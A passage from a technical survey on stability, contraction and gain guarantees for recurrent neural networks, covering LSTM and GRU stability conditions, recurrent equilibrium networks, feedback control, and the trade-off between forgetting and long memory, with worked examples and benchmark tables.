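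Bonassi and colleagues conclude that the condition does no harm when the plant is stable. They had used 2,000 random simulations to check that the tanks were stable. In their survey, they warn that enforcing stability on an unsuitable plant, such as one with a locally unstable equilibrium, may produce a poor model. They also note that choosing the weight of a stability penalty usually takes trial and error.

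ISS also implies an explicit bound on the network's outputs, but Bonassi and colleagues thought this bound might be too conservative to be useful. For the pH model, they instead simulated 2,964 random input sequences of 2,000 steps and used the largest output as an estimate. With confidence $1-10^{-6}$, the output for a new input sequence from the same distribution exceeds this value with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Unlike a certificate, the estimate does not cover longer sequences or inputs chosen by an adversary.

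### An LSTM condition in the maximum norm

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, repeat the LSTM argument in the maximum norm and obtain

$$\bar f + \bar i\,\|W_g\|_\infty < 1.$$

De Carli and colleagues' condition omits the output gate, and they expect a penalty with fewer parameters to make training more stable. The simplification makes the test stricter because it bounds the comparison matrix by its largest row sum. The matrix's spectral radius in the same norm, $\bar f + \bar o\,\bar i\,\|W_g\|_\infty$, is smaller and could also be used to prove ISS.

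The table shows how large the candidate weights may be under each ISS condition if all gates have the same upper bound. The LSTM conditions use different norms, so a network may satisfy any one of them and fail the others.

| Network and norm of $W_g$ | Source | Gates up to 0.6 | Up to 0.75 | Up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, column sum | Bonassi and colleagues | 1.04 | never passes | never passes |
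| LSTM, spectral | Terzi and colleagues | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| LSTM, row sum | De Carli and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| GRU, row sum | Bonassi and colleagues | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

De Carli and colleagues examined how the new test affects accuracy, using data from a shrink tunnel, an industrial oven that tightens plastic film around packs of bottles. Three-layer networks predicted twelve temperatures from seven inputs. LSTMs and GRUs trained with an ISS penalty had higher median fits than those trained without one, and all of them did better than a physical model with 74 parameters. De Carli and colleagues did not measure how many networks pass the new test and fail the old one.

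De Carli and colleagues suggest that the penalty improves generalisation, but the evidence is limited. Only one of the twelve experiments served as test data, and the networks without the penalty used layer sizes and learning rates tuned for the networks with it.

### Shrinking the invariant set

The conditions above assume that hidden states can come arbitrarily close to 1, although the proof gives the smaller bound $\bar o\tanh(\bar c)$. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, feed this bound back into the calculation. A smaller bound on the hidden state lowers the gate bounds, which shrinks the cell's invariant set and lowers the hidden-state bound again. Every repetition gives a valid invariant set inside the previous one. The resulting guarantee covers only runs that start in the smaller set, but this set always contains zero, where LSTMs usually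 start.

In one example, a single cell's gates each have recurrent weight 1, input weight 0.5 and bias 0.5, and its candidate has recurrent and input weights of 0.05. The left side of the δISS condition starts at 2.03, so the original test fails. One repetition lowers it to 0.81, and further repetitions lower it to 0.34. The bound on the cell state falls from 0.74 to 0.18 over the same repetitions.

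Yoshihara and colleagues tried the method on 20 LSTMs with random weights. Twenty repetitions of the method lowered the spectral radius of the comparison matrix by 32 per cent on average, and all 20 networks then passed the δISS test.

The result gives a bound on a network's recovery time. Suppose a faulty sensor disturbs the input for a while and then recovers. The recovery time is the number of steps after the fault ends until the output stays within a chosen tolerance of what it would have been without the fault. When the fault ends, the disturbed and undisturbed states both lie in the invariant set, so the distance between them is at most the set's diameter. From then on, the comparison system limits how long that distance can last. The bound depends only on the weights and the tolerance, and it is shorter when the spectral radius is lower. The distance takes 90 steps to shrink a hundredfold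 at a spectral radius of 0.95, and 11 steps at 0.65.

On a benchmark with two water tanks, the repetitions tightened the recovery bound much less than they had for the random networks. A likely reason is that training produces larger weights, and the method gains little when $\bar o\tanh(\bar c)$ is already close to 1. Yoshihara and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that pushed the spectral radius below $1-\varepsilon$. As they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5, recovery times tended to fall and prediction errors to rise. They expect the accuracy loss and the looseness of the bound to worsen in tasks that need long memory, and they recommend combining the guarantee with tests on data.

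### Replacing the gates

Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, consider the norm-based conditions too conservative and change the network instead. Their network is a virtual sensor in a control loop, estimating a quantity that no physical sensor measures. They want to use a Lur'e–Postnikov function, which adds integrals of the activations to the quadratic form $x^\top P x$ and so can prove stability in more cases.

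Gates prevent this because the integral of a product depends on the order in which its factors change. For example, integrating $\sigma(a)\,b$ over $b$ from 0 to 1 gives 0.25 if $a$ is still 0, but 0.37 if $a$ has already risen to 1. The printed proposition applies both factors to the same coordinate, where an integral does exist. But a GRU multiplies different signals, so the objection holds for it. The objection rules out only this type of Lyapunov function. A gate $z$ lies between 0 and 1, so a gated signal $p = zq$ still satisfies the sector inequality $p(q-p)\ge 0$, which a quadratic certificate for a single run can use.

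Their modified GRU replaces the update gate with a vector of constants learned in training, and adds the reset gate's output inside the tanh instead of multiplying by it. The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so the whole network fits the Lur'e form. On a NASA data set for predicting the remaining life of jet engines, the modified network's average error was 20.65, compared with 19.41 for a GRU and 21.24 for an LSTM. These differences are smaller than the spread across the modified network's trials.

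Hilgert and Schwung then tested stability for a simulated boiler with a three-neuron virtual sensor. They report that a solver found the linear matrix inequality (LMI) feasible within its tolerance of $10^{-5}$, which would prove global asymptotic stability. However, the strict LMI cannot have an exact solution, because the boiler model and the controller both contain integrators and the sector condition also allows a controller output that is always zero. La Bella, Farina and colleagues described this obstacle for global certificates.

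The example therefore does not establish stability, and Hilgert and Schwung did not apply the norm-based conditions to the same loop to measure any reduction in conservatism. They acknowledge that complex tasks may need larger networks than with ordinary gates, and that the LMI grows quadratically with the size of the hidden state.

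## Networks that are contracting by construction

If a certificate search fails after training, the network may fit the data but has no guarantee of contraction. A direct parameterization avoids this by mapping unconstrained parameters to weights that always make the network contracting. Ordinary gradient descent can then change the parameters freely, and the network remains contracting throughout training. This holds in exact arithmetic; a later section covers the rounding of exported weights.

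### Why the weights cannot simply join the search

During training the weights are unknown as well as $P$ and $Q$, so the contraction condition contains products of unknowns such as $A^\top P A$ and $QC$. The set of stable weights is not even convex. Consider

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A linear system with either matrix reaches zero within two steps, but the average of the two matrices has the eigenvalue 2, so the state of a system with that average can double at every step. The straight line between the weight matrices of two stable networks can therefore pass through those of unstable ones.

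Even after a change of variables makes the condition convex, training must satisfy a linear matrix inequality (LMI) at every iteration. Interior-point methods enforce the LMI with a barrier function, line searches and nested loops. Revay and colleagues note that this limits the methods to relatively small networks.

### Choosing the matrix first

Their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) adds one term to the Lur'e form:

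$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bw_t + B_u u_t + b_x, \qquad v_t = Cx_t + Nw_t + Du_t + b_v, \qquad w_t = \sigma(v_t).$$

The new term $Nw_t$ lets neurons feed one another within a time step. The output is a linear function of $x_t$, $w_t$ and $u_t$, plus a constant. The derivation for slopes in $[0,1]$ now gives the contraction condition

$$\begin{bmatrix} P & -C^\top Q \\ -QC & 2Q - QN - N^\top Q \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} A^\top \\ B^\top \end{bmatrix} P \begin{bmatrix} A & B \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

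To make this convex, multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and the neuron equation by $Q$. The new unknowns are $\hat A = EA$, $\hat B = EB$, $\hat C = QC$ and $\hat N = QN$. Also write $P = E^\top S^{-1}E$ with a positive definite $S$, so that $A^\top PA$ becomes $\hat A^\top S^{-1}\hat A$. The upper left block is now $E^\top S^{-1}E$, which is still nonlinear. Since $(E-S)^\top S^{-1}(E-S) \succeq 0$, this block is at least $E + E^\top - S$, and we can replace it by that smaller expression. A Schur complement, which trades an inverse matrix for an extra row and column of blocks, then turns the condition into

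$$H = \begin{bmatrix} E+E^\top-S & -\hat C^\top & \hat A^\top \\ -\hat C & 2Q-\hat N-\hat N^\top & \hat B^\top \\ \hat A & \hat B & S \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

Every entry is linear in the unknowns. The replacement doesn't exclude any network that met the original condition, because setting $E = S = P$ makes the two expressions equal.

The second step removes the constraint altogether. Instead of looking for unknowns that make $H$ positive definite, Revay and colleagues start from a matrix that is certain to be positive definite,

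$$H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I,$$

where $X$ is any square matrix of the right size and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. They then read the unknowns off its blocks:

$$\hat A = H_{31}, \quad \hat B = H_{32}, \quad \hat C = -H_{21}, \quad S = H_{33}, \quad E = \tfrac12\big(H_{11}+H_{33}+Y-Y^\top\big).$$

Here $Y$ is another free matrix. $E$ is invertible because $E + E^\top$ is positive definite, so $A = E^{-1}\hat A$ and $B = E^{-1}\hat B$ exist. The biases and the input and output weights don't affect contraction, so they are also free.

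A network with one state and one neuron shows the whole procedure. Let $N = 0$ and let $X$ have the rows $(1,0,1)$, $(-1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$,

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 \end{bmatrix},$$

so $E = 3.5$, $\hat A = 1$, $\hat B = 2$, $\hat C = 1$ and $Q = 1$. With an input weight of 1, the network is

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac27 x_t + \tfrac47\,\sigma(x_t + u_t).$$

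The gap between two runs shrinks to between 2/7 and 6/7 of its size at each step. Other choices of $X$ give other networks, all of which contract.

The construction guarantees some contraction factor below 1, possibly very close to 1. To guarantee a particular factor $\alpha$, one replaces $S$ in the upper left block by $S/\alpha^2$. The printed formula divides by $\alpha$ instead, which guarantees only the factor $\sqrt\alpha$.

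### The equilibrium layer and prescribed gains

The term $Nw_t$ makes the neuron outputs the solution of an equation, $w_t = \sigma(Nw_t + \dots)$, so the network could in principle have no next state or several. By the earlier result on Lyapunov diagonal stability, the equation has exactly one solution when $2Q - QN - N^\top Q$ is positive definite. This matrix is the middle block of $H$ and is positive definite for every $X$, so every $X$ gives a well-posed network.

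If $N$ is a full matrix, an iterative solver must find $w_t$ at every time step, and backpropagation requires another solve. In the acyclic variant, $N$ is strictly lower triangular, so each neuron receives signals only from neurons earlier in the list and a program can compute them one after another. This variant sets $2Q$ to the diagonal of the middle block and $\hat N$ to the negative of the part below the diagonal.

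To prescribe an incremental gain $\gamma$, one adds a positive semidefinite matrix, built from $\gamma$ and the input and output weights, to $X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ before extracting the blocks. The direct connection from input to output must also have a norm below $\gamma$. If this connection is a scalar, it can be set to $\gamma(1-m)/(1+m)$ with any $m > 0$, and a matrix version of the formula covers the general case. The same method can impose other incremental integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), such as passivity, which roboticists use to ensure stable contact with physical objects.

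### The price of a gain bound

Revay and colleagues measured how much these guarantees reduce prediction accuracy, using vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on the wing excites the aircraft, and the network predicts the readings of three accelerometers. The data come from seven experiments at different amplitudes, each with 73,728 samples. They used four experiments for training and three for testing.

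Every model had about 118,000 trainable parameters, which gave 340 neurons for a plain recurrent network, 170 for an LSTM, and 75 states and 150 neurons for a REN. The parameter counts include the auxiliary entries of $X$ and $Y$. Once the weights have been computed, an acyclic REN of this size has only about 40,000 parameters. Training ran for 70 epochs on sequences of 1,024 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell tenfold every 20 epochs.

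After training, gradient ascent searched for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The largest ratio found, called the attacked gain here, is a lower bound on the true gain. The error is the root mean square error relative to the size of the measured output.

| Prescribed gain bound | Acyclic: attacked gain | Acyclic: error | Full: attacked gain | Full: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
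| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

For the acyclic networks with bounds of 10, 20 and 40, the certified gain is at most 14 per cent above the true gain. For the network with a bound of 100, it could be as much as 65 per cent above. The attack may have missed the worst inputs, or the trained network's true gain may be below the bound, in which case a semidefinite program (SDP) could certify a smaller bound after training.

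The prescribed bound also seems to be conservative when it is loose. The attack found a gain of only 91 in the acyclic network without a prescribed bound, yet imposing a bound of 100 lowered the gain found by the attack to 60.6 and raised the error by a percentage point. This is plausibly because networks like the unrestricted one have a true gain below 100 but no certificate that proves it.

The first improvements in robustness add less error than later ones. A bound of 40 cuts the attacked gain by 60 per cent and adds 3.9 percentage points of error. Tightening the bound to 10 adds a further 9.9 points, which makes the error nearly twice that of the unrestricted network. In a demonstration with small input perturbations, the plain recurrent network had a gain of 980 and the LSTM had a gain of 290. The LSTM was slightly less accurate than the RENs with loose bounds, which means that much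 of its sensitivity did not improve its accuracy.

The equilibrium layer accounts for part of the REN's accuracy. An earlier contracting design without it had an error of 24 per cent, against 16 per cent for the acyclic REN. The REN that lets neurons feed one another in cycles had a higher error than the acyclic one in every comparison.

### What the construction covers

With $N = 0$, the class reduces to that earlier design, so it contains all stable linear systems and the previously known families of contracting recurrent networks, including echo state networks certified with a diagonal $P$. When $N$ can be nonzero, the class also contains every deep feedforward network, because one can stack all the layers into $w$ and place the weights between them below the diagonal of $N$. It also contains stable linear systems preceded or followed by a feedforward network. Revay and colleagues prove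 that every contracting member has a finite incremental gain, but its value is unknown unless one prescribes it. Prescribing a value restricts the class to the networks that this LMI can certify for that value.

The class excludes every network that does not contract. For example, training within the class can never produce the neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$, whose state keeps its initial sign forever. The next section examines this limit on memory. The class also excludes weights that produce a contracting network but have no certificate with a constant $P$ and a diagonal $Q$. The earlier example in which both rows of $W$ are $(3,-3)$ is one such case, although a REN without feedback can reproduce its behaviour after the first step.

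For continuous-time firing-rate networks, Gokhale and colleagues describe all the weights that pass their sharp test for slopes in $[0,1]$. A Schur complement turns the test into

$$(P+W^\top Q)\,Q^{-1}(P+QW) \preceq 4(1-c)P,$$

which holds exactly when

$$W = 2\sqrt{1-c}\;Q^{-1/2} Z P^{1/2} - Q^{-1}P$$

for some matrix $Z$ with norm at most 1. One can generate $Z$ as $X(I+X^\top X)^{-1/2}$ and $P$ as $Y^\top Y + \varepsilon I$ from free matrices $X$ and $Y$. For one neuron, with $r = \sqrt{P/Q}$, the formula becomes $W = 2\sqrt{1-c}\,Zr - r^2$. Its largest value is $1-c$, and it can be any smaller number, so strong self-inhibition remains available.

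The image classifiers mentioned earlier use this formula. On CIFAR-10 without augmented training data, a model with 134,000 parameters reached 78.27 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.0 per cent for a monotone operator network with 172,000 parameters. With augmentation, it matched a monotone operator network more than six times its size. These models classify an image from a network's resting state, so the results don't measure accuracy on sequences.

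Gated networks need a different construction, because a REN cannot multiply two varying signals. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, build a contracting variant of the gated recurrent unit (GRU). They treat it as a discretised differential equation $\dot z = \kappa g(z,o)$, where $z$ is the hidden state, $o$ the observation and $\kappa$ a speed setting. They require the Jacobian $J$ of $g$ with respect to $z$ to satisfy $J + J^\top \preceq -2I$ in the region where the network operates. They enforce this by limiting the norms of the weight matrices and choosing suitable hyperparameters.

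They aim to estimate the state of a physical system from its observations. Because the effect of the network's initial state dies out, its hidden state comes to depend only on the physical system. They prove that if the observations and their time derivatives determine the physical state, and a generic rank condition holds, then a large enough hidden layer with a large enough $\kappa$ retains all the information needed to recover that state. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

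In the experiment, the network corrected a mobile robot's estimate of its position, using wheel and motion sensors. The data covered 27 km and 18 hours of driving in four buildings, and a laser-based localisation system supplied the training targets. The contracting and ordinary GRUs both had two layers, and both produced much better estimates than the uncorrected one. Over five training runs each, the contracting GRU was more accurate than the ordinary one, and its results varied far less.

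The ordinary GRU also learned to forget its initial state in all 20 trials, each of which compared two copies started from different states. The constraint therefore probably excluded little that this task needed. However, these trials are not a certificate, and only the contracting design is guaranteed to forget its initial state for other inputs.

### Making certified networks cheaper

Evaluating a REN neuron by neuron wastes the parallelism of a graphics processor. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set $N = 0$ and replace the activations by a whole feedforward network $\phi$ that never enlarges a difference. Methods for building such networks already exist, including convolutional ones. The linear part then has to satisfy, for some $\alpha < 1$,

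$$V_{t+1} \le \alpha^2 V_t + |\Delta w_t|^2 - |\Delta v_t|^2.$$

Since $|\Delta w_t| \le |\Delta v_t|$, the gap measured by $V$ shrinks at every step. As before, one can construct suitable linear parts from a free matrix $X$. This argument relies only on a bound on the size of the changes in $\phi$, so it cannot account for ReLU and tanh being increasing. Training can partly compensate for this because it adjusts $\phi$ and the linear part together.

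On an Nvidia RTX 5090, the average inference times were as follows.

| Task | Acyclic REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| State estimation for a reaction-diffusion process, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Feedback control, per step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
| MNIST pixel by pixel, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 pixel by pixel, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

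The abstract reports speed-ups of up to an order of magnitude for training and inference, but these inference times differ by more than that. The advantage would probably be smaller on an ordinary processor, where computing neurons in sequence causes less of a slowdown. With similar numbers of parameters, R2DN was slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and CIFAR-10 but better at state estimation. Barbara and colleagues tested only contracting networks without a prescribed gain. Their construction for a prescribed gain omits the direct linear connection from input to output, which may limit accuracy when the bound is tight.

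Structured state-space models make the recurrence linear, with nonlinear functions only between layers. In *L2RU*, Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) prescribe an upper bound on the gain of such a model. If layer $i$ has a linear part with gain $\gamma_i$, a nonlinear function with Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$ and a skip connection that adds the layer's input to its output, its gain is at most $\gamma_i\zeta_i + 1$. They multiply these bounds and scale the final output matrix so that the product equals the chosen value. The product can be a loose bound, and three layers with $\gamma_i\zeta_i = 1$ already give a factor of 8.

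The linear part comes in two versions. The dense version covers almost every linear system of a given size whose gain is within the bound, but it has to run step by step. The diagonal version covers fewer of these systems but can process many time steps in parallel. When the task was to imitate a linear system with gain 3, the dense version recovered that gain once its bound was somewhat above 3, while the diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with much looser bounds.

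On measurements from two connected water tanks, with models of about 1,400 parameters, the dense version had an average test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train, while the diagonal version had an average error of 0.430 and took 13 seconds. The gain was trainable in this test, so the figures don't show how much worse the models would do with a fixed bound.

Massai and colleagues define the gain for single input sequences from a zero state, not for differences between two inputs. Because the recurrence is linear, the same calculation also bounds differences when the nonlinear functions are Lipschitz. However, the water-tank models used gated linear units, which multiply two signals. In their standard form, these units have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the incremental bound would not apply to those models.

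A trained REN can also be made smaller without losing its guarantee. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, restricts the state to a subspace spanned by the columns of a matrix $V$. After each update, he projects the new state back onto this subspace with

$$V\,(V^\top P V)^{-1}V^\top P.$$

This is an orthogonal projection in the distance defined by $P$, so it never moves two states further apart. The smaller network therefore keeps the contraction rate and the gain bound for every $V$ with linearly independent columns, with $V^\top PV$ as its certificate. An iterative algorithm chooses $V$ to reduce the error.

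The test used a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a gain bound of 2. When the network was reduced to 10 states, the output error was less than a tenth of the output. The method leaves the number of neurons unchanged. A test on a single random network also does not show how far a trained network can be reduced.

### Inside a feedback loop

Two contracting systems can form an unstable loop. Take

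$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.5\,z_t + x_t.$$

Each equation alone halves the gap between two trajectories at every step, but when the two are coupled, the sum $x_t + z_t$ grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. A contracting controller can therefore become unstable when it is connected to another system.

A gain bound is more useful here. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the product of the two gains is below 1. In the example each gain is 2, so the product is 4 and the condition fails. Massai and colleagues propose fixing the controller's gain below $1/\hat\gamma$ before training, where $\hat\gamma$ is the plant's known gain, so that the loop remains stable whatever the training data. This rule requires a stable plant, and a large plant gain severely restricts the choice of controller.

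The Youla parameterization, a standard tool for linear control, avoids the restriction on gain. It starts from a conventional controller that stabilises the plant. A model runs alongside the plant, and the network receives only the difference between the measurements and the model's predictions. If the model is exact, this difference depends on the disturbances but not on the network's actions. There is then no feedback loop through the network, so a contracting network keeps the closed-loop system stable.

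Revay and colleagues tried this on a simulated linear plant whose control signal had to stay between −5 and 5. They randomly generated a REN with 50 states and 500 neurons and trained only its output weights, which made the training problem convex. The controller quickly removed small disturbances and responded more gently to large ones. A linear controller had to respond in proportion to every disturbance, so it responded too weakly to small ones. The design guarantees stability, but training enforces the control limits only for the sampled disturbances.

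Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, add a REN to a quadrotor's position controller in the same way. They point out that when the model has errors, as real models always do, the difference between measurement and prediction also depends on the control signal. This creates a loop through the network, so stability requires a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant as well as contraction.

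Gokhale and colleagues reverse the arrangement and use the contracting network as a model of the plant. They give a second LMI for designing an integral controller. If both LMIs hold and the integral gain is small enough, the loop is asymptotically stable and reaches any constant target that the model can attain. They tested the design on a network of eight tanh neurons that models two water tanks. The theorem assumes that the slopes of all the activation functions stay above a positive number, which is true of tanh only while its inputs remain bounded. The guarantee is for the learned model, so whether it holds for the physical tanks depends on how accurate that model is.

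## Forgetting, finite windows and long memory

Every network that is contracting by construction forgets its starting state, whether or not the task requires this. Its behaviour on long sequences therefore follows from its behaviour on short ones, but it cannot retain some information.

### How long a window is enough

Run a contracting network up to time $t$. Start a second copy at time $t-k$ from the zero state and give it the same last $k$ inputs. Both runs receive identical inputs from then on, so the definition of contraction gives

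$$|h_t - h^{(k)}_t| \le K\alpha^k\,|h_{t-k}|,$$

where $h^{(k)}_t$ is the state of the copy. The copy is a feedforward network with $k$ layers that share their weights. If the initial gap is at most $D$, the difference falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ once

$$k \ge \frac{\log(KD/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\alpha)}.$$

For a tanh neuron, $D = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1$, the window is 51 steps for $\alpha = 0.9$, 528 for $\alpha = 0.99$ and 5,296 for $\alpha = 0.999$. The window grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$ but only logarithmically with the other quantities. For the two-neuron network with $\alpha = 0.61$, having $K = 10$ instead of $K = 1$ adds only about five steps.

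For a ReLU network, $D$ has to be derived from a bound on the inputs. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2019) consider inputs of size at most $B$ and an update that changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of input. If the network stays at zero without input and $K = 1$, its state never exceeds $D = L_xB/(1-\alpha)$. For $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8\,h_t + u_t)$ with $|u_t| \le 1$, $D$ is the bound of 5 found earlier, and the window is 28 steps for the same tolerance.

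### From one length to every length

With the window bound, checking sequences of one length is enough to bound the state at every length. Take the neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.8\,h_t + u_t)$ with $|u_t| \le 0.1$, starting at zero, and suppose its state must never exceed 0.45. The δISS bound derived earlier only limits the state to 0.5, which is too loose to prove this. But over 14 steps from zero, the state stays below 0.391, because the worst case is a constant input of 0.1, which drives it towards 0.3905. The final state of a longer run differs from the state computed from its last 14 inputs, starting at zero, by at most $0.8^{14}$, or about 0.044, so the state stays below 0.435 at every length.

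In general, suppose an output must stay below $y_{\max}$ and changes by at most $L_y$ per unit change in state. If the unrolled $k$-step network meets the stricter limit $y_{\max} - L_y\varepsilon$, which a solver-based verifier can check, then the contraction bound guarantees the original limit for all longer sequences. Shorter sequences need their own checks, unless they can be padded with leading zeros that leave the zero state unchanged, as in the example.

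Alternatively, the check can cover every starting state in an invariant set. It then needs no margin, because the true state $k$ steps ago lies in that set. The check is stricter than necessary, but the excess shrinks like $\alpha^k$ as the window grows.

The amount of computation depends on the certified $\alpha$. With 64 neurons and a window of 528 steps, the unrolled network has 33,792 activations. If the network forgets faster than certified, much of that computation is unnecessary.

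### Can feedforward networks replace recurrent ones?

Miller and Hardt asked whether sequence models need recurrence, and used the window bound to show that a feedforward network can reproduce the predictions of a trained contracting network. They also proved a version of this result for training, which is harder because small differences between gradients could accumulate over thousands of updates.

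Suppose the full network and its windowed copy start from the same weights, and a projection keeps both contracting throughout training. If update $i$ has step size $1/i$, the weights after $N$ updates differ by at most

$$\gamma\,k\,\alpha^k N^{\beta+1}.$$

For fixed $N$, this goes to zero as the window grows. However, $\gamma$ grows like $(1-\alpha)^{-2}$ and $\beta$ like $(1-\alpha)^{-3}$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and all the unspecified constants set to 1, $\beta$ is 1,000, and 10,000 updates would need a window of nearly 90,000 steps. So the theorem gives no practical window length for training. The bound also depends on the shrinking step size. Miller and Hardt give examples where it fails when the step size is constant or shrinks more slowly.

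Miller and Hardt trained networks with one recurrent layer to predict the next word in Wikitext-2, the next character in the Penn Treebank and the next chord in 382 Bach chorales, and to label the words of airline queries. For each task, they first tuned an unconstrained network, then retrained it with the same settings under a stability constraint. They kept the spectral norm of $W$ below 1 for plain networks, and for LSTMs they used a sufficient condition for stability that tightens quickly as the forget gate opens.

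| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely reduced the plain networks' performance. The LSTMs lost much of their advantage on text, but this loss can't be attributed to forgetting alone, because the constraint also excludes many LSTMs that forget.

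To separate the two effects, Miller and Hardt fed the unconstrained LSTMs real text and used gradient ascent to look for pairs of hidden states that moved apart. Even the worst pairs they found came closer together over about 80 characters or 100 words. This suggests that the better LSTMs were also forgetting on real text. The result is not a certificate, since the search may have missed worse pairs and other inputs may behave differently.

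Instability helped on short sequences. Unconstrained networks trained on short windows of the chorales predicted better than constrained ones, and they could stretch the gap between two hidden states by a factor of about 3.5 in one step. With longer windows, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

Miller and Hardt conjectured that feedforward networks can always approximate the recurrent networks trained in practice. Unrolling a recurrent network over $k$ steps multiplies the number of weights by $k$ unless the layers share them, so Miller and Hardt did not conclude that recurrence is unnecessary.

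Later work weakens the case for replacement. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, points to recent open language models such as Qwen3-Next, which alternate recurrent layers with attention, and proves that recurrence can save computation. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, an attention-only model with fixed depth and constant precision must write out a number of intermediate tokens that grows as a power of the string's length. A recurrent layer can track whether the count is odd or even as it reads the string, although a contracting network cannot do this for strings of every length.

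### Latches and parity

The neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ is a latch with two stable states, near 0.96 and −0.96. Runs that start at these states stay about 1.92 apart forever, whereas contraction would shrink the distance to zero.

With an added input, the latch $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + u_t)$ becomes a one-bit memory. A single input of 2 moves the state from −0.96 to just above zero, and the state then climbs to 0.96 with no further input.

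Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers*, proved a theorem about how this limitation affects pattern recognition. The task is to accept only strings made of one *a* followed by any number of *b*s. The strings *abbb…b* and *bbbb…b* are identical after the first letter, so a contracting network moves towards the same resting state on both. A continuous readout then gives nearly equal outputs, although the correct answers are 1 and 0.

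The theorem depends on strings of unlimited length, because for any finite set of strings, some contracting network can recognise them. Paaßen and colleagues cite an earlier result by Hammer and Tiňo that machines with a memory of only a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate contracting networks arbitrarily well. To overcome the network's limits, they add an external memory and a classifier that determines when to store the network's state and when to restore it. This breaks contraction only at those moments. With a suitable underlying network, the combined system can recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can.

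The argument also depends on the readout being continuous. In exact arithmetic, a readout that jumps at the resting state could still tell the two strings apart, however close their states. A computer cannot use such a readout for long, because at $\alpha = 0.9$ a gap of 1 shrinks in 350 steps to $10^{-16}$, about the precision of double-precision numbers near 1.

Parity is more demanding than the latch, which only has to keep its two states apart until an input writes a new value. Two runs of a parity tracker that start with the memories "even" and "odd" must give opposite answers after every bit of any shared input sequence. If the answers differ by 1 and the readout changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, the hidden states must always stay at least $1/L$ apart. A contracting network cannot maintain this separation, because contraction brings the states together under every shared input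 sequence.

A single neuron with a multiplied input can track parity:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2 s_t h_t), \qquad s_t = 1 \text{ for a zero},\quad s_t = -1 \text{ for a one}.$$

Each one flips the state between 0.96 and −0.96, and each zero holds it.

Steifer's construction shows that these impossibility results depend on exact arithmetic. His parity tracker is a head of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose memory is a matrix. It stores the parity in the last representable digit. To hold its value, the head multiplies the state by 3/4, and rounding restores the lost quarter. Steifer encodes each bit as two identical tokens so that the layer can flip its state in two stages. In exact arithmetic, all the updates contract with a factor of at most 3/4, so less than 1 per cent of any difference between two states would remain after 17 steps. With rounding, the head never loses the parity, so a correct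 contraction proof for the exact equations would not hold for the program.

### How fast old inputs fade

Many tasks need old inputs to keep some influence but don't need the network to store a bit forever. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, derives how close to 1 the contraction factor must be for such tasks.

The network reads independent, normally distributed shocks $Z_t$, and its state changes by $S_t = F(S_{t-1}, Z_t)$. Suppose a step never stretches a gap between states by more than $\alpha$. Let $L_u$ bound the effect of a shock on the new state, and $L_y$ the effect of the state on the output. A shock at lag $j$ enters the state once, passes through $j-1$ further steps and then reaches the output. The chain rule therefore bounds its influence by

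$$|\beta_j| \le L_y L_u\,\alpha^{j-1}, \qquad j \ge 2.$$

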